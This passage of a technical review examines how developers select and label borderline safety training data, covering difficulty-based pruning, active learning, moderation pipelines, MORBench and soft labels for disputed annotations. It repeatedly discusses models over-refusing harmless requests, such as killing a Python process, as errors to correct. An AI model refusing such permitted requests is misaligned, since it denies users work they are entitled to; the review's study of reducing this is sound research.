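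Mislabelling is an obvious possible cause. To test this, Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that mislabelling is not the main cause. However, swapping every pair also makes the correct labels wrong, which weakens the test. If a third of the hard pairs were mislabelled, for example, the swap would correct that third and corrupt the other two thirds.

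Their own explanation is that the hardest pairs are beyond the model's ability. As evidence, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, the largest models could benefit from nearly all of their difficult examples, but three small models are weak evidence for this.

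Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked pairs by their margin in implicit reward, which they call the reward gap, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. Across four datasets, training on these pairs beat five other ways of choosing the same amount of data. It also beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

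The two methods measure almost the same thing. The loss on a pair is −log σ(gap), so the pairs with the smallest gaps have the highest losses. Qi and colleagues keep the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues discard, and both papers include UltraFeedback among their datasets.

The results may conflict because the two groups used different models to judge difficulty. Gao and colleagues trained their judges from the same starting point as the final model. Qi and colleagues typically used a separate model that had already been through preference training, and a pair that is hard for that model may not be hard for the one being trained. The match between the judge and the model being trained does seem to matter somewhat. When Gao and colleagues trained a larger model on examples ranked by a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking. This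 is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, which remains unresolved.

Neither paper isolates borderline cases. Qi and colleagues describe small gaps as boundary cases, but they rank the gaps by signed value, so the pairs where the model scores the wrong response furthest above the right one come first. If the scoring model gets more than 10% of the pairs wrong, the selected 10% contains only its mistakes and leaves out the pairs it scores almost equally.

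In safety data, a plainly harmful request has a high loss if the model is very likely to answer it, and so does a question about killing a Python process if the model is very likely to refuse it. People can easily judge both cases, and safety training exists to correct both mistakes. A developer who followed the advice of Gao and colleagues and automatically removed the hardest examples could discard the ones that correct these mistakes. It would be safer to treat a high loss as a reason to check the label.

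### Do examples that divide people matter more?

The experiments so far varied how close an example was to harmful training data or how difficult it was for a model. They don't show whether examples that people disagree about have a special effect, since models often have high confidence on those examples.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing which examples move the boundary. Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to requests on gender-related topics. Each of the 1,761 request-response pairs received about three ratings on a five-point scale, and raters disagreed on 85% of the pairs. The team then fine-tuned seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Training on all the ratings reduced the models' toxicity score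 by 0.242, compared with 0.039 for training only on pairs with unanimous ratings.

The unanimous set was also far smaller, which weakens the result as evidence for disputed examples. If raters disagreed on 85% of the pairs, only about 260 were left, and any set that small might have done poorly. A random sample of 260 pairs from the full data would have made a fair comparison. The definition of disagreement is also broad, since a 4 and a 5 on the scale count as different ratings. The outcome was toxicity, which a model can reduce by answering more politely without changing how often it refuses.

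Other studies of disagreement do not separate its effect from that of difficulty for a model. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset for training safety classifiers that draws its borderline requests from the mistakes of an existing classifier. Human annotators agreed only moderately on these requests (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and most disagreements were by one step on a four-step scale of harm. The paper's controlled experiment changes only the labels, so it tests their quality and not the value of disputed requests. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), which covers requests that combine images and text, reports that 50 examples selected by disagreement outperformed an ordinary set seven times as large. It also uses disagreement to find cases near a difficult boundary, so the result does not show whether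 disagreement or difficulty made the examples more useful.

An experimenter could separate the effect of annotator disagreement from that of model uncertainty by taking requests that a model refuses about half the time and dividing them into those on which annotators agree and those on which they split. Training one copy of the model on each group, with equal numbers of examples and the same surrounding data, would show whether disagreement has an additional effect. The disputed group would need at least two runs, one with the requests labelled "answer" and one with them labelled "refuse". If the boundary ended up in very different places in these two runs, the choice of label would matter more than the decision to include the examples.

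## Finding borderline cases

A developer may have millions of logged requests but only enough money to have people label a few thousand. Most of the requests are easy to judge, so labelling a random sample would use most of that budget on clear cases. With active learning, the developer instead spends the budget on requests that are difficult for the current model. The developer scores the unlabelled requests with a model, sends the top-ranked ones to annotators, retrains the model on their labels and repeats.

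### How choosing saves labels

Suppose requests are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the severity scale used earlier, and the policy refuses everything above some unknown score. The developer wants a cutoff that misjudges at most a share e of all requests. For e = 0.01, the cutoff has to be within 0.1 points of that score.

If the developer labels randomly chosen requests, it gets ones near the threshold only by chance. With n labels, a line halfway between the highest "answer" and the lowest "refuse" misclassifies about 1/(2n) of requests on average. Reducing this average to 0.01 takes about 50 labels, and being 95% sure that the error is below 0.01 takes about 150.

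Choosing which requests to label takes far fewer labels than labelling at random. The developer starts with a request at 5. If the label is "answer", the threshold must be higher, so the next request is at 7.5. Each label halves the range where the threshold could be, so after n labels the midpoint of that range is off by at most 2^−(n+1) of the scale. Six labels guarantee an error below 0.01. In general, to reach an error of e, random labelling needs on the order of 1/e labels and choosing needs about log₂(1/e). *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, an MIT course page, gives the same rates. The gap widens as the target gets stricter. For e = 0.0001, random labelling needs about 5,000 labels and choosing needs 13.

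This calculation assumes that a single number describes each request, that the developer knows this number and can find a request at any value it needs, that the threshold is sharp, and that every label is right. Real requests meet none of these conditions fully. Wrong labels are especially harmful because a single one permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If annotators err 10% of the time, the chance that all six labels are right is only 53%. Taking the majority label from three annotators at each step raises that chance to 84% but requires 18 labels.

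More votes don't help if annotators split evenly because their values differ. The savings should therefore be largest for surface-dangerous requests, which annotators can label reliably.

### Rules for choosing requests

The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the requests with the highest entropy

H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i. With only two labels, entropy is highest when p is 0.5, so ranking requests by |p − 0.5|, smallest first, gives the same order. A classifier produces p directly. For a chat model, p is the refusal probability B(x), which the developer can estimate by sampling several responses and counting refusals. With 20 samples, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the ranking is rough.

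Another rule looks for disagreement among several models. If v_y of M models vote for label y, the vote entropy is

V(x) = −Σ_y (v_y/M) log(v_y/M)

This ignores how confident each model is. A refinement called BALD takes the entropy of the models' average prediction p̄ and subtracts the average of their separate entropies:

I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose two models both give a request a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The average is 0.5 and H(p̄) is 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the score is 0. If one model gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5 but the score is 0.71. The request in the first case may be ambiguous, whereas in the second case one of the models is badly wrong, and a label shows which.

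Both rules score requests one at a time, and the top of the ranking can fill up with versions of the same request. Retraining after every label would prevent this, but it costs too much with a large model, so developers label in batches and need some way to keep each batch varied. One way is to turn the requests into vectors, group them into clusters and take the most uncertain request from each cluster. Coreset selection ignores uncertainty altogether. It picks a set S that makes

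max_x min_{s∈S} d(x, s)

as small as possible, where d is the distance between two requests, so that no request is far from a labelled one. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026), in *Introducing GIST*, describe a newer algorithm that trades variety against usefulness and comes with a mathematical guarantee on the result.

*Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) compared four of these options on about 11,000 Reddit posts. The task was to sort posts into self-harm, medical, legal, financial, emergency and harmless. Each option chose 100 posts over five rounds, guided by a small BERT classifier that started with 150 labelled posts. A person labelled the chosen posts, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of each that kept its label. The researchers then trained five small classifiers on each dataset. The table gives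 their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and here counts every category equally.

| Strategy | Emergency examples (of 600) | F1, human labels only | F1, with variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| Most uncertain | 24 | 53.6 | 65.4 |
| Coreset | 0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Most uncertain in each cluster | 30 | 55.8 | 67.7 |

Combining clusters with uncertainty worked best, and the benefit carried over to classifiers that weren't used to choose the data. However, the variations raised the scores by 12 to 15 points, far more than any choice of strategy did. The comparison between strategies also used very little data. Each post had five variations, so a dataset with 30 emergency examples instead of 12 had only about three more emergency posts, and the researchers built each dataset only once. The task was also to recognise a topic, which is easier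 than deciding whether to answer.

### Selection in moderation systems

Companies have used these rules mainly to train classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose data for its moderation system. The main difficulty was that harmful content was rare, with only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involving self-harm. OpenAI scored a large random sample of its traffic with the latest classifier, then drew requests for labelling in three parallel streams: requests chosen at random, requests that scored above a threshold for some category of harm, and requests with scores closest to 0.5.

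To compare this with random selection, Markov and colleagues started two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, choosing about 2,000 of 500,000 production samples each time. About 40% of the samples from the three streams contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the classifier trained on the streams' samples was better in every category. The test doesn't show which stream was responsible. The high-scoring stream finds plainly harmful content as well as borderline cases, and for rare harms the plainly harmful content alone could account for much of the gain.

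In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first used a language model to discard comments that weren't about immigration, which cut the pool from about 278,000 comments to 26,000. On a labelled part of this pool, they tested four rules for choosing training comments, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, with ten random seeds each. None reliably beat random selection. Entropy, one of the uncertainty rules, came closest. With 530 human labels, it scored between 0.2 and 2.6 F1 points higher than random selection, depending on the classifier. With labels from GPT-5.2, the difference ranged from 2.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

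Selection helped a lot in OpenAI's traffic, where most requests were irrelevant, but it helped little in Hakimi and colleagues' study once a lightweight filter had removed the irrelevant comments. It therefore makes sense for developers to filter by topic first and be sceptical of elaborate selection rules after that. But Hakimi and colleagues measured accuracy over the whole test set, where most comments may be far from the boundary, so their rules could still have improved borderline decisions without changing the score much.

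Cost is another reason to question whether to select comments for labelling at all. The 530 human labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled the entire filtered pool for $28. Three of the four classifiers did better with the machine labels, by about 5 to 7 points. But the machine labels were poor on some topics. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. It would be sensible to have a model label most of the data and have people label the topics where a small human-labelled sample shows that the model does badly.

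Google's advertising team looks for pairs of similar ads that a language model labels differently. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) first have the model label ads as, for example, clickbait or harmless, then cluster each group separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, they send the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels to experts. They split the experts' labels at random into a training set and a test set, and repeat the process until the model stops improving.

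A model of 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more when it was trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled ads than when it was trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. Its kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model of 1.8 billion parameters did no better with the expert-labelled ads than with the crowdsourced ones. These results do not show how much selecting the ads helped, because the labels also came from better annotators and about 40% of the chosen ads broke the rules, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced ones. Neither model was also trained on a few hundred random ads with expert labels for comparison. Krause and Chang say that the method needs expert labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably.

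### Searching inside the model

All these methods require the model's decision on each request, which for a chat model means generating a response and judging whether it is a refusal. Pan and colleagues avoid this with RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling), which examines a model's internal representations to look for harmless requests that the model is likely to refuse.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, first wrote 2,000 harmful seed prompts for each combination of seven languages and twelve categories, such as privacy and malware. It then rewrote each seed into five harmless requests that still sound suspicious. In one of the examples that guided it, a question about breaking into a house becomes a question from someone who has lost their keys and needs to get into their own home without damaging it. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o moderated the rewrites to remove any that were still harmful.

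Next, the method finds anchors, which are harmless requests that many models refuse. A rewritten request τ qualifies if at least a share α of M models refuse it:

Σₘ 1[model m refuses τ] ≥ αM

The researchers used three sizes of Llama 2 and three of DeepSeek-R1, and kept 120 anchors per language. They also collected harmful anchors from the seeds.

The third step finds the direction that leads from harmful requests to wrongly refused ones inside the model that the developer wants to test. Let h(τ) be the model's last-layer representation of a request and g a projection onto a few main directions of variation. The steering vector is

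v = mean of g(h(τ)) over the refused anchors − mean of g(h(s)) over the harmful anchors

scaled to length 1. If c is the average position of the harmful anchors, each remaining request gets the score

score(τ) = (g(h(τ)) − c) · v / ‖g(h(τ)) − c‖

The score is the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the vector from the harmful anchors to the request. It is 1 if the request lies in the same direction as the refused anchors. Scoring a request takes one pass through the model and doesn't require generating or judging a response.

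The score measures direction but not distance, so a request far inside the harmless region can score as high as one at the boundary if both lie along v. The method therefore depends on the earlier rewriting step to supply suspicious-sounding requests. In plots for several models, the selected requests did lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues built MORBench, a test set of 8,400 requests, from the 100 highest-scoring ones for each language and category. Llama-2-7B refused 61% of the English requests, compared with 6% of the pool they came from. For most other models the increase was small in absolute terms. DeepSeek-R1-14B's refusal rate rose from 5% to 9%, and Baichuan2-13B's from 0.3% to 1.6%. Even Llama-2-7B refused only 8% of the French requests and 16% of the Japanese ones.

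The researchers also trained two models on 2,400 requests, either chosen by RASS or drawn at random from the same pool. They used direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4o's response as the better one and the model's own as the worse one. The table shows the refusal rates after training.

| Model and test | No extra training | Random selection | RASS selection | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
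| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 0.5 |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench-Hard | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench-Hard | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 1.3 |

RASS beat random selection in all four comparisons, but the gains are tiny. On a test of about 1,000 requests, a 1.3-point gain means about 13 fewer refusals. The measurements also cover only refusals, so a model that had become more likely to answer any request would have scored just as well.

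The training pairs may explain part of the disappointing result. Before training, the models refused only a quarter to a third of MORBench. If they refused the training requests about as often, both responses in most pairs answered the request, and training on them taught the model to write like GPT-4o rather than to stop refusing. A developer could prevent this by keeping only the requests that the model refuses, but finding them requires generating the responses that RASS was meant to avoid. RASS also requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it to test other companies' closed models.

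### Writing boundary pairs

A developer can also write borderline cases instead of searching for them. The usual method is to take a harmful request and make the smallest edit that changes the right response. The table starts with the cleaning-products request and shows three attempts to write a harmless version of it.

| Request | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How do I mix cleaning products to make my flatmate ill? | None | Refuse |
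| How do I store cleaning products so they don't make my flatmate ill? | Intent | Answer; a good partner |
| Which cleaning products make people ill when mixed? | Intent removed | Unclear; needs its own label |
| Which cleaning products would my flatmate like? | Topic | Answer; too far away to be useful |

The first and second requests involve the same products, flatmate and illness, so a model that learns to treat them differently can't rely on those details. The third is a dual-use request, and putting it in the "answer" half without asking anyone would settle a policy question by accident. The model would learn little from the fourth, because it probably answers such questions already.

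López-Ávila and colleagues automatically generate pairs of harmful and harmless requests about political manipulation. A model turns each original harmful request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same topic. It varies how strongly the harmful version calls for refusal to produce clear, borderline and mixed cases, and a filter rejects garbled or off-topic pairs. Rewriting the harmful request too is a useful precaution, because if only the harmless one were generated, the model being trained could tell them apart by style. Training on such pairs can sharply reduce over-refusal near the boundary, with some loss of correct refusals.

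*Membrane* (2026), a paper on defences for AI agents, describes a similar procedure for HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that has no harmless counterparts. For each harmful request, a model writes another that is close in topic and style but that a safety system should answer. People then check the results.

Even in careful pairs, if every harmless half includes "safely" or "legally", the model can learn that the word makes a request acceptable, and anyone with bad intentions can add it. Presumably for a similar reason, instructions in the RASS template bar Mixtral from using words such as "legal", "ethical" and "safe", though one of the template's own examples includes an instruction to avoid anything illegal. OpenAI had the reverse problem with a classifier that could treat the words "all immigrants" as hateful by themselves, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples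 with that phrase were hateful. Markov and colleagues addressed such biases by putting either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, into the same insulting sentence. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, many built on such contrasts, raised the classifier's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

A simple test for shortcuts is to train a small classifier on single words from the requests. If the classifier can tell the two halves of the pairs apart, the wording gives away the answer and the pairs need rewriting.

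### How selection goes wrong

Uncertainty sampling tends to select bad data. A model's prediction may be uncertain because the request is garbled or cut off, and such a request provides no information about the boundary. Other requests look difficult because an earlier annotator mislabeled them. The warning signs are that annotators skip a growing share of requests and that a careful reviewer finds many "difficult" cases obvious. The first remedy is to filter out broken text before ranking and to let annotators reject requests.

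To find wrong labels, Markov and colleagues split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They flagged the items where the model and the label disagreed, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every flagged item. Developers who skip this check risk confusing errors with real disputes. For example, *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on data in which every 2-to-1 vote is marked "borderline". These votes account for 44,763 examples, or 5.5% of the total, and some may have split because one voter made a mistake.

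Near-duplicates are easy to detect, because most of a batch falls into a few clusters. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), a family of moderation models, Google took the examples whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, then picked from their clusters in turn until the batch was full. This reduced about 134,000 mostly synthetic examples to 15,000. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024), Fuxman, Chia and colleagues review only one ad per cluster and copy the verdict to the others. This saves a lot of work on clear cases but is dangerous near the boundary, because the two examples in a good boundary pair are almost identical and would probably land in the same cluster, where one of them would get the wrong label.

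Some cases are difficult for only one model. In MORBench, for example, requests that Llama 2 handles badly cause Baichuan2 few problems. Such cases are useful to a developer correcting a single model, because they reveal that model's mistakes, but they are a defect if the developer reuses the data for a new model or publishes it as a general test. Developers can detect this problem by checking whether other models handle the selected requests easily. Choosing requests that several models handle badly keeps the data useful for longer, and rescoring the pool with each new model removes cases that no longer matter.

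The most serious failure is harder to see because the batch looks fine. A model that is confidently wrong about some kind of harm gives it a probability near 0, so uncertainty sampling never selects it. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on machine labels were especially prone to this. The share of a classifier's errors with a confidence above 0.9 was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model. One sarcastic comment about cultural assimilation could be read either way, and classifiers trained on each of the three kinds of label chose the same wrong reading with a confidence of 0.88 or more.

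The usual remedy is to label some requests that the selection rule would skip. OpenAI's random stream does this, and Google kept 10% of its high-confidence examples for *ShieldGemma*. Developers can also use a random sample to estimate how often the model errs in ordinary use, which they can't do with a batch of chosen cases. If people check 300 random requests and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

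Random samples contain too few examples of rare harms, so developers have to search for them deliberately, one category at a time. At OpenAI's rate of 0.04%, 2,000 random prompts would contain fewer than one about self-harm on average. OpenAI had GPT-3 write self-harm examples from templates that varied the narrator, setting and writing style. It also asked staff to try to fool each new classifier before release. They found that one gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

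The filter applied before selection can also miss relevant cases. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Taiwan, uses scores from two existing moderation tools to decide what people will annotate. A local slur that neither tool recognises might never reach the annotators. Hakimi and colleagues tested their own filter by having GPT-5.2 look for comments about immigration among 500 that the filter had discarded. GPT-5.2 found none, though as they point out, a check by people would be stronger evidence, since two language models can miss the same things.

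## Labelling cases on which annotators disagree

Developers usually have about three annotators label each case, then train on the majority's label. This works well for clear cases, but for a request like the closed-room question, the label can depend on which annotators happened to label it.

### How much annotators disagree

Published disagreement rates for safety data range from about 10% to more than a third. Each measures something different, so a developer can't use them to rank datasets.

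The lowest disagreement rates come from language models that label in place of people. Oesterling and colleagues had two OpenAI models and three from Alibaba's Qwen family judge responses in the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the responses. The researchers expect people to disagree more often, since earlier work found that models disagree less than human annotators do.

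*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of dialogues labelled by 12 people, with at least three labels for each whole dialogue. It reports agreement of about 74% but doesn't name the measure, so the rate of disagreement is unclear. If 74% of pairs of labels matched, then 26% conflicted. If all three annotators agreed on 74% of the dialogues, only about 17% of pairs conflicted, because one of the three pairs in a 2-to-1 vote still agrees.

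For *Paved with True Intents*, six students relabelled 1,275 requests from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, whose original labels were automated. The label changed for 27.5% of the requests, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial requests, which disguise their aim (as role play, for example), 18.7% went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of ordinary requests. The students labelled only requests for which a classifier's predictions had been uncertain, so the share of labels that would change across the whole dataset is probably lower. The new labels seem somewhat better. The paper reports that switching to them, with everything else held fixed, raised a safety classifier's average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811.

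Crowds and experts can differ more than that. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, so the experts probably applied a stricter standard or recognised violations that the crowd missed.

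DICES also has enough raters to compare agreement within demographic groups, but the result depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability statistic. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, by the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer.

Demographics are a weak guide to how any one person will label a request. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline requests from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. The figures for traits understate how much they contribute to disagreement, because some of the variation is between requests, which traits can't explain. Even so, a demographically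 balanced panel doesn't capture most of the disagreement.

Experts can disagree too. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. These low values may overstate the disagreement, because the correlation also falls when the responses are alike, and the four chatbots may well have given similar ones. The average deviation was 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for those about ADHD, so the psychiatrists disagreed only slightly more on some of the most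 dangerous topics.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues trace disagreement to the three sources introduced earlier: errors in doing the task, an ambiguous policy and differing values. The remedy for errors is quality control, and for ambiguity it is a clearer policy, which the next section covers. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow, or how to accommodate several.

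A developer can test for errors by showing annotators some requests twice. An annotator who misread a request will often change the label the second time, while one with a different standard will probably give the same label again. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues couldn't run this check.

Another test is to ask annotators which words led them to their label. HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, records these words. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined posts on which the annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, the two had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted identical ones.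 They seem to have relied on the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful, though the overlap is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a short post leaves few words to choose from and pairs with the same label overlapped about as much.

Ambiguity and differences in values are harder to tell apart. One of the psychiatrists' scales asked how well a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict of values. But the scale evidently allowed both readings, and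 a rule on whether the reminder was required would have made the ratings much more consistent, even if neither psychiatrist changed their mind.

### Inferring the rules an annotator follows

Asking every annotator for reasons is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead use what they call Annotator Policy Models to infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone.

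The researchers used GPT-4o to list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related items, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. To find which of these concepts each text contains, they used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. Texts contain about ten concepts on average. The concepts record only what a text mentions, and whether a mention matters depends on the annotator's policy.

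The simpler of two versions fits a logistic regression to each annotator's labels:

P(unsafe | x) = σ(b + Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x)), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here cⱼ(x) is 1 if text x contains concept j and 0 otherwise, and b sets the probability when no concept is present. Suppose b is −3 and one annotator's weights are 2 for "toxic gas" and 1.5 for "closed room". The closed-room question has a total of 0.5 and a 62% chance of an "unsafe" label. For an annotator who gives "toxic gas" the same weight but "closed room" none, the total is −1 and the chance is 27%. Comparing the weights shows which concept the two disagree about. The other version learns rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B are both present, or if C is".

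Because no weight can be negative, a concept can only make a text look less safe. Oesterling and colleagues chose this constraint to rule out nonsensical explanations such as "safe because it mentions food". However, the regression also can't represent an annotator who treats a chemistry lesson or an accident at home as a reason to answer, and such details often determine whether to answer a dual-use request.

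The researchers first tested the method on the five model annotators. On BeaverTails, the regression predicted 73% to 82% of each model's labels correctly and the rules predicted 71% to 83%, though the rules caught only 47% to 78% of the "unsafe" labels. Accuracy was similar on WildGuardMix with the same concepts. These results are modest, because pairs of the original annotators conflicted on only 10% to 20% of the items, so copying another annotator's labels would have matched 80% to 90% of them. Some of the differences between two fitted policies may therefore be fitting errors.

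Two further tests are more encouraging. The researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted policies recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit texts to remove the concepts that, according to a policy, led to an "unsafe" label. The annotator's new label matched the policy's prediction in most cases, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

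Oesterling and colleagues then fitted rules to each human rater in DICES and looked for ones that the experts' labels did not support. Three patterns emerged:

- Some raters made the task error described earlier and judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's response.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't specify whether that was enough.
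- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions that invited the user to continue with a harmful topic, which the policy didn't settle either.

The study also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while those from Generation X or older were more likely to accept it. In another, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and only the college-educated raters called this unsafe. These examples are useful for discussing policy, but with 350 conversations, they are weak evidence about the groups.

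The analysis includes all 123 raters, even the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, so simple quality checks might have caught some of the task errors. It also examines only why raters said "unsafe" when the experts said "safe". The crowd's majority verdicts rarely differed from the experts' in that way. Much more often, the majority said "safe" and the experts said "unsafe", and those cases remain unexplained.

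### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would refuse the closed-room question and 40% would answer it. A panel of three random annotators votes "refuse" with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The developer trains on "refuse" 65% of the time and "answer" 35%. If a second panel labels the same question, its verdict will differ from the first panel's with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or 46%. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as agreement among annotators rises.

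| Annotators who would refuse | Panel of three says "refuse" | Two panels conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 46% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 99% | 1% |

The label for the closed-room question determined whether the model refused every request between 3.75 and 5.75 on the severity scale used earlier. With three annotators, that label is close to a coin toss. A panel would need about 65 people to reach "refuse" 95% of the time, and 40% of annotators would still think the label was wrong.

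Three votes also don't reliably show which requests are contested. A request that 60% of annotators would refuse gets a unanimous vote 28% of the time, and one that 95% would refuse gets a split vote 14% of the time. If these clear requests are ten times as common as the contested ones, they account for about two thirds of all split votes. A developer who marks every 2-to-1 vote as borderline will therefore collect mostly clear cases. Asking ten more people about each split request would usually separate the clear from the contested. Starting from two votes to refuse out of three, a request that 95% would refuse would end up with 11 or 12 out of 13, and one that 60% would refuse with about 8.

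### Keeping the split in the label

A soft label records the 60/40 split and trains on it directly. Suppose annotators compare a flat refusal of the closed-room question with a warning about fumes, and 60% prefer the refusal. In the reward model, the difference in scores, Δ, should satisfy σ(Δ) = 0.6, which gives

Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A majority label erases this number. It records only that the refusal won, and the loss −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as Δ grows, so training widens the gap as if everyone had agreed. With a soft label, the loss is

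−0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ)

and the push on Δ is 0.6 − σ(Δ). It stops at 0.41 and reverses beyond that. When the model is undecided, with Δ at 0, the push is 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the soft label gives the request a fifth of the influence. A request that divided people evenly would have no influence at that point. Soft labels therefore reduce the extra weight of borderline cases only where people disagree. A question about killing a Python process, which confuses only the model, keeps its full weight.

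The trained model may not reproduce the annotators' split. In direct preference optimisation, the gap in implicit reward is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses. A gap of 0.41 corresponds to about 60% of votes favouring refusal. With β at 0.3, the value used in *Paved with True Intents*, that gap moves a model from indifference between the two responses to a 79% preference for the refusal. With β at 0.1, the figure is 98%. Supervised fine-tuning on the individual votes would instead teach the model to refuse about 60% of the time.

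Soft labels have done well outside safety. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority labels on judgements of logical inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate on each dataset, and their predicted distributions were on average 32% closer to the annotators', by a standard measure of difference.

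Muhumuza and colleagues found less benefit for hate speech. They trained the same small language model on HateXplain in three ways. One version learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs to make a prediction.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
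| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
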